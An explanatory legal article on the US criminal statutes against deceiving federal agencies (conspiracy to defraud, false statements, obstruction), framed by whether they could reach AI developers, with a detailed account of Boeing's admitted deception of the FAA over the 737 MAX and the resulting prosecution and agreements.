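# Conspiracy to Defraud, False Statements and Obstruction: The Criminal Law Behind Candor Toward US Regulators, and Whether It Reaches AI Developers

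## What does US law require of a company that answers a federal agency?

A small group of federal statutes makes it a crime for people and companies to deceive the agencies they deal with. Agencies learn much of what they know about a product from the company that makes it. Aircraft makers explain their designs to the Federal Aviation Administration, and some AI developers let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models under voluntary agreements. No general statute requires a company to volunteer information in these dealings, so it may usually withhold whatever no rule requires it to report. But if it deceives the agency when it does speak, it risks committing a felony.

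The main requirements come from three criminal provisions in title 18 of the U.S. Code: section 371 on conspiracy to defraud the United States, section 1001 on false statements, and section 1505 on obstructing agency proceedings. Congress wrote none of them with AI in mind, and it is less clear how they apply to a voluntary arrangement like CAISI's than to an ordinary regulator.

### Duties to disclose and the prohibition on deceit

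A duty to disclose obliges a company to hand over information, sometimes before anyone asks for it. The duty must come from a statute, a rule, the terms of a licence, or an agreement. The Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution Of Business Organizations*, the internal guidance federal prosecutors follow when deciding whether to charge a company, treats a disclosure of misconduct as "voluntary" only if the company had no existing obligation to make it. Its examples of such obligations are regulations, contracts and earlier settlements with the Department or a regulator.

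The Clean Air Act makes it a crime to knowingly omit material information from a document that the Act requires a company to file or keep, as the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with Volkswagen sets out. Information is material if it is capable of influencing a decision of the body that receives it. An engineer who knowingly leaves a material test result out of such a document can commit this crime even if everything in the document is true.

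A company can also take on a duty by signing an agreement. In its *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) with the Department of Justice, Boeing promised to promptly report any evidence or allegation that its employees or agents had committed fraud against a government agency, a regulator or an airline customer. The duty was to last as long as the agreement, which had a basic term of three years.

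The prohibition on deceit, by contrast, does not depend on any obligation to speak. According to the Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024), the criminal penalties exist because courts, Congress and agencies need truthful information to make informed decisions. If an agency asks a company for a test result that no rule entitles the agency to see, the company may decline. But if the company sends an invented figure instead, its right to decline is no defence.

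Incomplete answers are harder to classify. According to the Department of Justice's *Concealment*, an entry in an archived manual for prosecutors, section 1001 covers half-truths "if there is a duty to speak the truth." So even in a prosecution for deceit, a company's disclosure duties may determine whether leaving something out was a crime or merely unhelpful.

### The three statutes

Section 371 applies when two or more persons conspire to commit a federal offense, or to defraud the United States or any of its agencies "in any manner or for any purpose", and at least one of them acts to carry out the plan. "Defraud" has an unusually wide meaning here, and the government need not lose any money. The official notes to the U.S. Code quote *Haas v. Henkel*, an early twentieth-century case in which the Supreme Court read the statute to include any conspiracy to impair, obstruct or defeat the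 lawful functions of a government department. A lawful function is the agency's proper work, such as evaluating an aircraft or testing emissions.

Section 1001 is the general false-statements statute, and one person acting alone can violate it. It punishes anyone who knowingly and willfully makes a materially false statement, uses a document containing one, or hides a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device". The text does not require an oath.

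Section 1505 of the U.S. Code, *Obstruction of proceedings before departments, agencies, and committees*, punishes anyone who corruptly obstructs, or tries to obstruct, a pending agency proceeding or an inquiry by Congress. A separate paragraph covers withholding or falsifying material that the government has demanded in a civil antitrust investigation.

| Statute | What it forbids | Whom it protects | Maximum penalty |
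|---|---|---|---|
| Section 371 | Agreeing to impair an agency's lawful function by dishonest means, or to commit any federal offense, with at least one act to carry out the plan | The United States and its agencies | 5 years in prison and a fine; less if the planned offense is only a misdemeanor |
| Section 1001 | Material false statements, false documents, and concealment by trick, scheme or device | All three branches of government, with exceptions for some dealings with Congress and for parties' submissions to judges | 5 years in prison and a fine; 8 years in cases involving terrorism or certain sex offenses |
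| Section 1505 | Corruptly obstructing a pending agency proceeding or a congressional inquiry, or trying to | Federal departments and agencies, and Congress | 5 years in prison and a fine; 8 years in cases involving terrorism |

### How a company can be guilty

A company can speak only through people, and US law can treat their crimes as its own. The leading decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909), which departed from the view of Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, that a corporation could not commit a crime. Two of the railroad's traffic managers had agreed to give a Detroit sugar dealer a secret rebate, generally five cents off a published freight rate of 23 cents per 100 pounds. Federal law required railroads to charge the published rate. A jury convicted the company and one of the managers, and the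 trial court fined the company $108,000.

The railroad argued that the fine punished its innocent stockholders and that no board of directors could have authorized a crime. The Court rejected these arguments. The managers had authority to set freight rates and had used it, and the Court saw "no good reason" why the company should not answer for their knowledge and purposes. The Court was also concerned that laws against rebates had failed when only individuals faced punishment, because the companies kept the benefit.

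The statute in that case expressly made a railroad responsible for its agents' acts, but federal courts now apply a general rule, which they call *respondeat superior* after its counterpart in civil law. As the Department of Justice states the rule, the employee must have acted within the scope of his or her duties and must have intended, at least in part, to benefit the company.

Neither condition protects a company much. In *United States v. Automated Medical Laboratories* (1985), which the same guidance discusses, a company argued that the guilty employee had acted only to advance his own career. The appeals court upheld the conviction because his advancement depended partly on the company's avoiding trouble with the Food and Drug Administration. The company need not actually benefit, and it can be convicted even if it prohibited the conduct and management tried in good faith to enforce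 the prohibition. An employee whose job is to answer a regulator's questions, and who lies to spare the employer a delay, will normally satisfy both conditions even if no executive knew.

Weissmann and Newman, in *Rethinking Criminal Corporate Liability*, argue that this goes too far. They would add an element to the offence, so that prosecutors would also have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the company lacked reasonable policies and procedures to prevent the employee's conduct. They find support in Supreme Court decisions that narrowed companies' civil liability for their employees. The change would matter most to a company with a serious compliance program and one dishonest employee. Such a company now has to rely on the judgment of prosecutors, who weigh the quality of the program before charging and may charge only the individuals. That is much weaker protection than a defence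 the company could put to a jury.

### Who can bring a case

Only the Justice Department prosecutes these crimes. An agency that discovers it was misled can refer the matter to the Department and help with the investigation. In the Boeing and Volkswagen agreements, for example, the only government parties are Justice Department offices.

Prosecutors do not have to act on a referral. The Department of Justice gives them "substantial latitude" over whether to charge and whom. For companies, they consider, among other things, how serious and widespread the wrongdoing was, whether the company has offended before, whether it cooperated, and how much a conviction would hurt employees and investors who did nothing wrong. They must also consider whether civil or regulatory penalties would be adequate. This favors a company whose regulator has strong powers of its own. An agency that cannot withdraw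 a licence or impose a penalty depends much more on the Justice Department's willingness to take the case.

The Justice Department's policy is to pursue individuals whenever it can prove a case against them, even if their company settles. A corporate settlement can protect them only in extraordinary circumstances or under an approved policy such as antitrust leniency.

### Fines and time limits

A company cannot go to prison, so the court sentences it to a fine, probation or both under section 3551 of the U.S. Code. During probation, the company must meet conditions that the court sets. The Department of Justice gives the maximum term as five years for each count.

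Section 3571 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code sets the maximum fines. For a felony, an individual faces up to $250,000 and an organization up to $500,000. Subsection (d) matters far more to a large manufacturer, because it lets the court instead impose up to twice the gross gain from the offense or twice the gross loss to others, whichever is greater. If a company saves $100 million by misleading an agency, the maximum rises to $200 million. If its customers also lose $300 million as a result, the maximum is $600 million.

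A judge may not use this rule where calculating the gain or loss would "unduly complicate or prolong" the sentencing, and the rule adds nothing where the deceit produced no measurable gain or loss. An answer that merely misleads an agency about a product's risks might therefore expose the company to a fine of no more than $500,000 per count.

Within the statutory maximum, the federal Sentencing Guidelines recommend a range of fines based on the seriousness of the crime and the company's culpability. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Criminal Liability*, the Guidelines start from the premise that a totally corrupt corporation "should be fined out of existence", as far as that maximum allows. The agencies concerned can also decide to make a convicted company ineligible for government contracts.

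Prosecutors usually have five years to bring a charge. Under section 1001, the period starts when someone makes or submits the statement, according to *18 USC Section 1001 False Statements* by the law firm Burnham & Gorokhov. For a conspiracy under section 371, it starts with the last act that any member takes to advance the plan. Prosecutors therefore generally can't charge an isolated lie that an agency discovers six years later, even if the company hid it well.

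### Pleas and agreements

Prosecutors can take a company to trial, but they often negotiate instead. A company that pleads guilty is convicted, and the Department of Justice tells its prosecutors to put enough facts on the record that the company cannot later claim to be innocent. The parties may agree on the sentence, and under one form of plea agreement, a judge who accepts the deal must impose that sentence.

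In a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), prosecutors file a charge but suspend the case while the company meets set conditions, such as paying money, cooperating and improving its compliance program. A company that completes a DPA avoids a conviction, but its admissions remain. In its agreement with the Department of Justice, Boeing admitted a written statement of facts and promised not to dispute it if the prosecution resumed. It also waived its right to a speedy trial, and the agreement would lapse if the court refused to stop the speedy-trial clock. Prosecutors could extend the term by up to a year if they decided that Boeing had knowingly broken its promises.

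In a non-prosecution agreement (NPA), the government promises not to prosecute, or to drop a charge already filed, in return for similar conditions. If prosecutors have not filed a charge, a judge is not involved.

None of these outcomes has the legal weight of a contested ruling, because no court had to decide whether the prosecutors' reading of the statute was right. A DPA is good evidence of what a company admits it did and of what prosecutors think a statute covers.

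On March 10, 2026, the Department of Justice issued its first corporate enforcement policy for all criminal cases except antitrust. Prosecutors will now decline to charge a company that voluntarily discloses its misconduct, cooperates and repairs the damage, unless there are certain aggravating circumstances. According to an article on LexBlog, the policy provides a non-prosecution agreement for "near miss" cases, while guilty pleas and deferred prosecution agreements remain available for the rest. Foley & Lardner reports in *DOJ Announces First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* that these non-prosecution agreements last less than three years, require no outside monitor, and set a fine 50 to 75 percent below the bottom of the Sentencing Guidelines range.

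Those rewards are for admitting misconduct to prosecutors, which differs from being candid with a regulator at the start. Under the Department of Justice's general principles, a disclosure is voluntary only if the company makes it to the Department itself, before an investigation is imminent, and had no existing duty to disclose the misconduct.

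## When does deceiving an agency become a conspiracy to defraud the United States?

Prosecutors used section 371 against both Boeing and Volkswagen, and it is in some ways the widest of the three statutes. Congress never defined "defraud" in it. The courts gave the word its unusually wide meaning, and some lawyers think they have stretched it too far.

### The two clauses

Section 371 has an offense clause and a defraud clause. The offense clause covers agreements to commit a crime that another federal statute defines, such as filing a false tax return. Prosecutors who rely on it must prove at least the intent that the other crime requires. The defraud clause does not refer to any other statute. Prosecutors charged Boeing under the defraud clause alone and Volkswagen under both clauses in a single count.

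Confusing the clauses can undo a conviction, as Judge Moritz (2025) explained for the Tenth Circuit, a regional federal appeals court, in *United States v. Kearney*. Victor Kearney had left trust income off his tax returns for five years, and prosecutors charged him under the defraud clause. But the trial judge gave the jury the circuit's standard instruction for the offense clause, which required jurors to decide whether Kearney had agreed with someone "to violate the law" and did not mention deceit.

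That omission mattered because Kearney's defence was that he had trusted his tax lawyer, who had since pleaded guilty and testified against him. The jury could convict without deciding whether Kearney himself had agreed to deceive anyone. The trial judge had also told jurors that relying on a lawyer's advice was a defence to the false-return charge, without mentioning the conspiracy charge. The appeals court threw out the conspiracy conviction.

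### What prosecutors must prove

Courts usually list four elements for the defraud clause, all of which involve intent: an agreement, a lawful government function that the conspirators agree to obstruct, deceitful or dishonest means, and at least one overt act to carry out the plan.

The agreement can be informal. According to the Ninth Circuit's *11.2 Conspiracy to Defraud the United States*, a model instruction that trial judges adapt for juries, the conspirators need not settle every detail. They must share a plan, and each must join it knowing at least one of its aims and intending to help achieve it. It isn't enough that they met, discussed matters of common interest or acted in similar ways.

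Because the crime lies in the agreement, the plan does not have to work. If two managers agree to give an inspector false data and one of them starts preparing it, both have committed the crime, even if the inspector never sees the data. A manager who does the same thing alone has not violated section 371, though section 1001 may well apply once the data reaches the inspector.

The overt act is easy to prove. Any member of the conspiracy can perform it, and it can be a lawful act, such as arranging a meeting with the agency. The jurors do not have to agree on which act it was.

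Almost any legitimate work of a federal agency can count as a lawful function. Courts have applied the clause to tax collection, housing inspections, FBI investigations and the work of the Securities and Exchange Commission. In a case in federal district court in Massachusetts, prosecutors accused the defendants of conspiring to defraud the Food and Drug Administration of its "right" to conduct its affairs free from fraud and dishonesty. Prosecutors must identify the function with some specificity, and their description can make the case harder to prove.

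### How "defraud" came to cover obstruction

The broad meaning of "defraud" grew out of a case about cotton speculation. In *Moses Haas v. William Henkel* (1910), prosecutors alleged that Haas had conspired with a Department of Agriculture statistician, who was to leak the government's cotton crop reports before publication and falsify one of them so that the group could speculate on the market.

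The Supreme Court rejected Haas's argument that a conspiracy to defraud the United States must cost the government money. It observed that such leaks would in fact destroy much of the value of reports that were expensive to produce, but held that a plan to impair the lawful function of a government department was enough. Here, that function was compiling and publishing statistics. The Department was not regulating Haas, so an agency's work can qualify even if the agency has no power over the people who deceive it.

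Read literally, the Court's words in *Haas* would cover any plan to obstruct the government's work. Prosecutors relied on that reading against thirteen people who had conspired to circulate handbills urging men not to register for the draft. In *Hammerschmidt et al. v. United States* (1924), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that reading and reversed the convictions. Chief Justice Taft explained that deceit was undisputed in *Haas*, so the Court had no reason there to decide whether the crime required it.

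Taft then wrote the definition that courts still use. Conspiring to defraud the United States primarily means cheating the government out of money or property, but it also means obstructing a lawful government function "by deceit, craft or trickery, or at least by means that are dishonest." The handbill campaigners had defied the draft law openly, so they had not conspired to defraud the government. By the same logic, a company that openly refuses to give a regulator a document does not defraud the government, though it may face other penalties.

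Later decisions left this definition in place. *Dennis v. United States* (1966) concerned false affidavits in which union officials denied being Communists. The Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to use the defraud clause even where the same conduct violated another criminal statute.

The Court came closest to narrowing section 371 in *McNally v. United States* (1987), when it held that the mail-fraud statute protected only money and property. Congress responded with a new statute on schemes to deprive people of "honest services" (DLA Piper, 2025). The Court did not extend *McNally*'s narrower reading to section 371, because it saw section 371 as protecting the government itself and the mail-fraud statute as protecting individuals' property. In *Tanner v. United States*, decided the same year, the Court repeated that section 371 covers any conspiracy to impair a department's lawful function.

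### Whether the conspirators must break another law

A company accused of misleading an agency may argue that no statute or rule required it to tell the agency anything. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia answered this argument in detail in *United States v. Concord Management & Consulting LLC* (2018). Prosecutors accused Concord, a Russian company, of funding an online campaign around the 2016 presidential election, in which participants posed as Americans. The indictment alleged a conspiracy to impair the Federal Election Commission, the Justice Department and the State Department in administering rules on disclosing foreign involvement.

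Concord asked the court to dismiss the charge. It argued that the indictment did not identify any other law Concord had agreed to violate, and that lawful conduct does not become a crime just because someone hides it from the government. Judge Dabney Friedrich disagreed, holding that section 371 itself makes it illegal to agree to obstruct an agency by deceit. The question was therefore whether the conduct was deceptive and meant to frustrate the agencies' work.

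Friedrich drew on *United States v. Kanchanalak* (1999), in which the defendants argued that they could not have impaired the Election Commission's work because they had no duty to report their identities to it. The court replied that the defendants were charged with using deceit to stop the Commission from doing its job, though prosecutors still had to prove the deceit.

Friedrich accepted that failing to disclose something is deceptive only if the law required its disclosure, and the prosecutors agreed. One of them told her that without such a duty, saying nothing is "just complying with the law." Breaking a duty to disclose can count as deceit even if the breach would not be a crime by itself.

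The prosecutors had described the lawful function as administering disclosure requirements, which created a further difficulty because much of the alleged deceit was aimed directly at private parties. Friedrich found it hard to see how lies to private parties could impair that function if the requirements did not apply to Concord's activities. She warned that the prosecutors might have to prove at trial that the planned conduct would have required disclosure. The alleged lies on visa applications did not raise this problem, because the applicants had told them directly to the State Department.

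The ruling makes the defraud clause easier to use than section 1001 in one respect, because prosecutors need not prove materiality. Friedrich said so in response to Concord's argument that the false visa answers were not material. This is one trial judge's view, in a decision that took the indictment's allegations as true. The Justice Department dropped the case against Concord in 2020, before trial.

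However, the defraud clause requires deceit. In *United States v. Caldwell* (1993), the Ninth Circuit reversed a conviction because the trial judge had not told jurors that the defendants must have agreed to obstruct the tax authorities by deceitful or dishonest means. The court said that section 371 does not criminalize everything done to make the government's job harder. A company can therefore refuse interviews and contest every document request without violating the clause, as long as it does not deceive anyone, even if the agency loses a great deal of time.

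### Whom the conspirators must mean to obstruct

The defraud clause protects only the United States and its agencies. In *Tanner*, which concerned an electricity cooperative that had borrowed money under a federal guarantee, the Supreme Court explained that the crime's most important feature is its target. Federal support for a private body does not by itself make deceiving that body a conspiracy to defraud the United States. But the clause does cover conspirators who use a private company or a state office to deceive a federal agency.

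Prosecutors have lost cases because they did not prove that the defendant meant to interfere with an agency's work. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia discusses one in which the defendant passed off cheap wine grapes as a more expensive variety, which would lead the wineries that bought them to send inaccurate reports to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms. An appeals court found that any harm to the Bureau's work was incidental, because prosecutors had offered no proof that the seller intended it.

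In another case, a man used a fraudulent record to get a commercial driver's licence from the state of Florida. Federal rules set minimum requirements for these licences, but no evidence showed that he knew of any federal connection, so the court overturned his conviction too.

Obstructing the agency must be one of the conspirators' objectives, though it need not be the main one. It can be a step towards making money or winning an election, but a merely foreseeable side effect is not enough. If a manufacturer's staff exaggerate a product's safety in an advertisement, they do not defraud a federal agency just because officials read it. The case against them would be much stronger if they sent the advertisement to the agency to influence a safety review.

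Concord also argued that prosecutors had to prove it knew the election and foreign-agent laws. Friedrich required only that the company know what government function it was obstructing, and a general awareness that US agencies collect this kind of information was enough. The Third Circuit had required more in *United States v. Curran* (1994), a case about disguised campaign donations, and the Justice Department's guidelines had assumed a stricter standard for election cases. The Department revised those guidelines while Concord's motion was pending, and Friedrich gave no weight to either version.

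The Ninth Circuit suggests that judges tell jurors, where the evidence supports it, that someone who misunderstood the law in good faith did not intend to defraud, even if the misunderstanding was irrational, but merely disagreeing with the law is no excuse.

### Criticism of the defraud clause

Critics first object on historical grounds. Temkin (2023), in *Is the 'Klein' Conspiracy Doctrine Doomed?*, points out that Congress enacted the original section 371 in 1867, when "to defraud" commonly meant getting someone else's property through intentional misrepresentation. Courts normally assume that Congress uses a legal term in its settled sense. If they had done so here, a plan to mislead an agency without taking anything from it would fall outside the clause. The Federal Tax Crimes Blog (2025) asks more bluntly whether it is too much to require fraud for a crime of conspiring to defraud.

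On this view, judges created much of the crime and left its limits vague. "Lawful function" can describe nearly everything an agency does. Taft's phrase "or at least by means that are dishonest" also seems to cover conduct that falls short of deceit, though he did not explain what that might be.

Some judges have shared these doubts. In the Second Circuit's *United States of America v. Coplan (Nissenbaum)* (2012), four partners and employees of the accounting firm Ernst & Young challenged their convictions over tax shelters. The court acknowledged "infirmities in the history and deployment of the statute" but held that Supreme Court precedent bound it, so only "a higher authority" could pare the clause down to its core. It upheld two convictions and reversed the other two because the evidence was too weak.

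Since then, the Supreme Court has continued to narrow other fraud statutes. In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), as the Second Circuit's *United States v. Moslem* (2025) notes, it rejected the "right-to-control" theory of wire fraud, which treated depriving people of information they needed to manage their assets as taking their property. A defendant can similarly argue that deceit that only deprives an agency of information should not count as defrauding the United States.

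The trend is not uniform, though. The law-firm article *In Unanimous 'Kousisis' Decision, US Supreme Court Widens Scope* describes a painting contractor who lied about using a disadvantaged business as a supplier on public projects. The contractor argued that the state had received the work it paid for, but the Court sided with the prosecutors.

The main reply to the critics is that these decisions interpret different statutes. Joel Lingat, the head bookkeeper of a New York moving company that paid its movers off the books, argued that the recent rulings had undermined the defraud clause. In *United States v. Lingat* (2025), the Second Circuit found that none of the decisions he cited had cast doubt on the clause's scope. It refused to limit the clause to money and property and upheld his conviction. The order does not set a precedent, but it applies earlier decisions that do.

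Courts have rejected the argument that the crime is too vague. In *Concord*, Friedrich reasoned that people have had fair notice since the Supreme Court settled the definition in 1924, and that the need to prove both deceit and an intent to obstruct keeps innocent conduct out. The First Circuit rejected a similar challenge by a consultant and a housing official, according to The Habitat Group. This reasoning works well when someone tells an agency an outright lie, since that person can hardly claim to be surprised by the charge. But the clarity of the rule does little to answer the historical objection that Congress enacted a different one.

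The government has mostly won other recent appeals. In an opinion reproduced in *Anne M. Lynch v. United States of America* (2025), the First Circuit upheld conspiracy-to-defraud convictions against a lobbyist and the former head of a state police union, but reversed several of their other convictions. Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Criminal* (2026) reports that three people convicted of the same crime in a tax case lost their appeal on every ground. The government lost in *Kearney*, but the judges there enforced Taft's definition without narrowing it.

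Lower courts have little freedom to go further while *Haas* and *Hammerschmidt* remain good law. The Supreme Court showed no sign of abandoning them in *Trump v. United States* (2024), a presidential immunity case. It called section 371 "a broadly worded criminal statute" and repeated that the statute can cover any conspiracy to impair a department's lawful function.

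## What did Boeing admit, and what became of the charge?

In January 2021, Boeing admitted that it had conspired to defraud the United States by deceiving one office of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about the 737 MAX. Two of these airliners had crashed less than five months apart, killing 346 people. The Department of Justice's *Criminal Information* (2021) charged the company with a single count under the defraud clause of section 371. Prosecutors suspended the case under a deal with the company, revived it after Boeing broke the terms, and dropped it in 2025 without a trial.

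### The office that set pilot training

Before a US airline can fly a new model, the FAA must decide whether the aircraft is airworthy and how much training its pilots need. For the 737 MAX, separate groups with different staff and managers made these two decisions. The Aircraft Evaluation Group (FAA AEG) decided the training by comparing the plane with its predecessor, the 737 Next Generation, and choosing a level of "differences training" from Level A to Level E, the most intensive. It then published its decision in a report, along with information that Boeing had to include in pilots' manuals and training materials.

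Boeing wanted no more than Level B training, which a pilot could finish in a few hours on a tablet. Level D generally meant a session in a full-flight simulator. Airlines might have to buy simulators costing millions of dollars and could lose revenue while their pilots trained. Cheap training therefore gave airlines that already flew 737s a strong reason to stay with Boeing rather than switch to a rival's new plane. In 2014, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX joked that if the company lost Level B, he would take the blame for costing it "tens of millions of dollars".

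He led the team responsible for giving the FAA AEG all the information relevant to its report. In the statement of facts attached to its 2021 agreement with the Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that he and a second technical pilot knew the AEG relied on them for this information.

### A true statement that went out of date

The 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, which made its nose tend to pitch up in a high-speed wind-up turn, a corkscrew-like manoeuvre outside normal passenger flight. To meet airworthiness standards, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down by adjusting the horizontal tail.

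In June 2015, the chief technical pilot and other employees told the FAA AEG that MCAS could activate only in such a turn, at about Mach 0.6 to 0.8, or 60 to 80 percent of the speed of sound. That was true of the original design. Boeing later extended the range down to about Mach 0.2, so that MCAS could activate at nearly any speed the plane flew, including around takeoff and landing. It told the FAA staff who judged airworthiness about the change, but not the FAA AEG. In August 2016, the FAA AEG, unaware of the change, provisionally settled on Level B, assuming that Boeing would make no significant changes to the plane's systems.

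On November 15, 2016, the chief technical pilot was flying a simulator when he noticed MCAS operating at low speed. He messaged his colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told them. That was a fair point about the 2015 briefing, but both men now knew that the FAA AEG was relying on outdated information. Prosecutors dated the start of the conspiracy to that month.

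Neither man corrected the mistake. When an FAA AEG employee asked the chief technical pilot about the simulator flight, he did not mention what he had learned. Around the same time, a senior Boeing engineer confirmed to him that MCAS could activate outside high-speed turns. On November 22, Boeing sent back a draft of the FAA AEG's report in which he proposed deleting a reference to MCAS. He wrote that they had agreed to leave it out "since it's outside normal operating envelope." On January 17, 2017, he repeated the request by email, giving much the same explanation.

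The FAA AEG agreed. The report it published in July 2017 required only Level B training and did not mention MCAS. The manuals and training materials for US airlines didn't mention it either.

After the first crash, in October 2018, the FAA AEG learned that MCAS had activated during the flight and could do so at low speeds. The second technical pilot told an AEG employee that he had not known this before. Boeing also admitted that he caused the company to give the AEG a misleading presentation about the removal of MCAS from the report. A second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, and the United States grounded the model three days later.

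### How the facts fit section 371

Boeing agreed that these facts proved the charge beyond a reasonable doubt. It also accepted that both pilots had acted within the scope of their jobs and partly to benefit the company, which made Boeing responsible for what they did.

| What prosecutors must prove | What Boeing admitted |
|---|---|
| An agreement | The company, through its two technical pilots, conspired to deceive the FAA AEG from about November 2016 to December 2018 |
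| A lawful function to obstruct | The FAA AEG was evaluating MCAS, writing its report and setting pilot training |
| Deceitful or dishonest means | The pilots hid the wider speed range and used an outdated reason to have MCAS removed from the report |
| Intent to obstruct | They withheld what they knew to avoid any action that could threaten the training decision |
| An overt act | The chief technical pilot sent the January 2017 email; in July 2017, an employee sent the finished report to at least two airlines |

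The evidence of an agreement looks weakest. Boeing's statement quotes no message in which the two men decided to hide the change. Without the company's admission, a jury would have had to infer a shared plan from what both men knew, the training level they wanted to protect, and the emails they both received. The law allows that inference, but a defence lawyer could have contested it.

Boeing deceived the FAA mainly by failing to correct a statement that had been true when Boeing made it. Failing to disclose a fact is deceptive only if there was a duty to disclose it, as the judge in *Concord* accepted. Boeing admitted that the pilots understood it was "their responsibility to update the FAA AEG" about relevant changes to the flight controls. But its admissions did not identify a regulation that imposed the duty, and no court had to decide whether the pilots' role and the earlier briefing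 created one.

Prosecutors also had evidence of more than silence. In the January 2017 email, which they listed as the first overt act, the pilot accurately recalled that the FAA AEG had agreed to leave MCAS out, but the reason he gave was no longer true because MCAS now covered much of normal flight. The Justice Department described the pilots' conduct as a mixture of misleading statements, half-truths and omissions. The case therefore better supports prosecuting a company that keeps relying on an outdated fact than one that merely fails to volunteer an update.

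Another part of the FAA had known about the wider speed range all along. Prosecutors therefore identified the FAA AEG as the office whose work Boeing had obstructed, and defined that work narrowly. On their theory, telling one office the truth does not excuse deceiving another. At trial, Boeing could have argued that its openness elsewhere in the FAA showed it was not trying to hide the change. This argument would have been weaker for the two pilots, who knew which office lacked the information.

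### The 2021 agreement

Under the deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), Boeing had to pay about $2.51 billion. Less than a tenth of this, $243.6 million, was a criminal penalty. Another $1.77 billion was compensation for airlines that had lost money when the 737 MAX was grounded, and Boeing could count what it had already paid them toward that amount. The remaining $500 million was for the families of people killed in the crashes.

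The penalty equalled Boeing's estimated savings from avoiding simulator training and was the lowest fine in the recommended range, which went up to $487.2 million. Prosecutors gave Boeing only partial credit for cooperating, because its response had frustrated their investigation for the first six months.

Prosecutors did not require an independent monitor, partly because the misconduct had not been widespread and senior managers had not facilitated it. Another reason was that other employees had told the FAA's airworthiness staff about the change to MCAS, although that disclosure had not prevented the charge.

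The Justice Department had negotiated the agreement without consulting the victims' families. According to the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the Department had told a representative of some families in February 2020 that Boeing was not under criminal investigation. It later apologized and blamed an internal miscommunication. In 2022, Judge Reed O'Connor of the federal district court in Fort Worth, Texas, ruled that family members who had come forward were victims of the conspiracy. In 2023, he found that the Department had violated their right to confer with prosecutors, but decided he could not rewrite the agreement.

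### The trial of Mark Forkner

Only one person faced trial over the deception. In October 2021, a grand jury indicted Mark Forkner, the former chief technical pilot, on two counts of fraud involving aircraft parts and four counts of wire fraud. O'Connor dismissed the aircraft-parts counts, ruling that MCAS was not a "part" under the statute. Boeing had conceded that it was one in its 2021 statement of facts, but the parties left that concession out of the version they signed in 2025. In March 2022, a jury acquitted Forkner of the wire-fraud counts.

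Prosecutors had not charged Forkner under section 371, so the jury did not have to decide whether he and a colleague had agreed to obstruct the FAA AEG's work. To convict him of wire fraud, prosecutors had to prove a scheme to obtain money or property, and they argued that he had deceived airlines to get their money for Boeing.

The acquittal still mattered to the case against Boeing. Jurors do not give reasons, but these jurors may have doubted that Forkner meant to deceive anyone, and intent to deceive would also be a central issue in a section 371 trial. Forkner, however, was free to dispute facts that Boeing had admitted and could not contest.

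### The breach and the rejected plea

The agreement was due to expire on January 7, 2024. Two days earlier, a door plug (a panel covering an unused exit) blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Paul Cassell, a lawyer for the families, argues on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that the accident exposed Boeing's failure to meet its safety obligations under the agreement.

Prosecutors had six months after the term ended to decide whether Boeing had complied. On May 14, 2024, they told the court that it had not, because its program for preventing and detecting fraud was inadequate. The Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) gives the details. Boeing relies on factory records to certify to the FAA that each plane is airworthy. Yet it had received hundreds of reports that workers were not following the rules for marking jobs as complete, and it had not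 adequately tested whether its training on the problem worked. In April 2024, it disclosed false entries at its 787 factory in South Carolina.

The breach was therefore a failure to guard against fraud, and prosecutors did not have to prove a new conspiracy. The agreement let them decide for themselves whether Boeing had broken its terms. The later account of the breach gives the prosecutors' views, which Boeing did not adopt.

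In July 2024, Boeing agreed to plead guilty, serve a term of probation and accept an independent monitor. O'Connor rejected the deal on December 5. According to Good Morning America (2025), he objected to a diversity, equity and inclusion provision. In his later decision on dismissing the case, he wrote that he had also objected because Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice of monitor (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025).

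### Why prosecutors dropped the case

The parties signed a non-prosecution agreement (NPA) on May 29, 2025, with a trial due in June. Boeing again admitted that the facts amounted to a violation of section 371. It agreed to pay another $243.6 million penalty and $444.5 million to the families, and to invest at least $455 million in compliance, quality and safety. A consultant chosen by Boeing would assess its compliance program and report to prosecutors. In return, prosecutors would ask the court to dismiss the charge.

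The government presented the agreement as the more certain way to hold Boeing to account. In a filing quoted by the aviation news service ch-aviation (2025), it said the agreement would benefit the public immediately and avoid the "uncertainty and litigation risk" of a trial. If a jury acquitted Boeing, the company might escape any further punishment. Prosecutors also pointed to improvements in Boeing's compliance program and to closer FAA oversight since January 2024.

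Prosecutors also disputed what a trial would achieve. According to AirlineGeeks' *DOJ Motions to Dismiss 737 MAX Lawsuit* (2025), they argued in their motion to dismiss that families who wanted a trial assumed prosecutors would present a broader case. The charge concerned only what two pilots had hidden from the office that set training requirements, so a trial might have revealed little about who designed MCAS or approved the change.

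The families disagreed about the agreement. Boeing's lawyer later told the appeals court that more than 60 families supported it and dozens more did not oppose it, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court*. Those who objected said it let Boeing pay to avoid a conviction. Experts cited by Fortune (2025) said a conviction could have put Boeing's federal contracts at risk.

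They also argued that the fine was not the largest possible. The combined penalty of $487.2 million was twice Boeing's admitted gain. Doubling the airlines' losses instead, using the $1.77 billion compensation figure in the 2021 agreement, would have raised the limit to $3.54 billion. However, prosecutors would have had to show that the conspiracy caused the airlines' losses from the grounding, which a judge might have found too complicated to settle at sentencing.

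### Why the judge could not refuse

Rule 48(a) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure requires prosecutors to get a judge's permission to dismiss a charge. Judge O'Connor granted it on November 6, 2025, although he thought much of the government's reasoning was poor.

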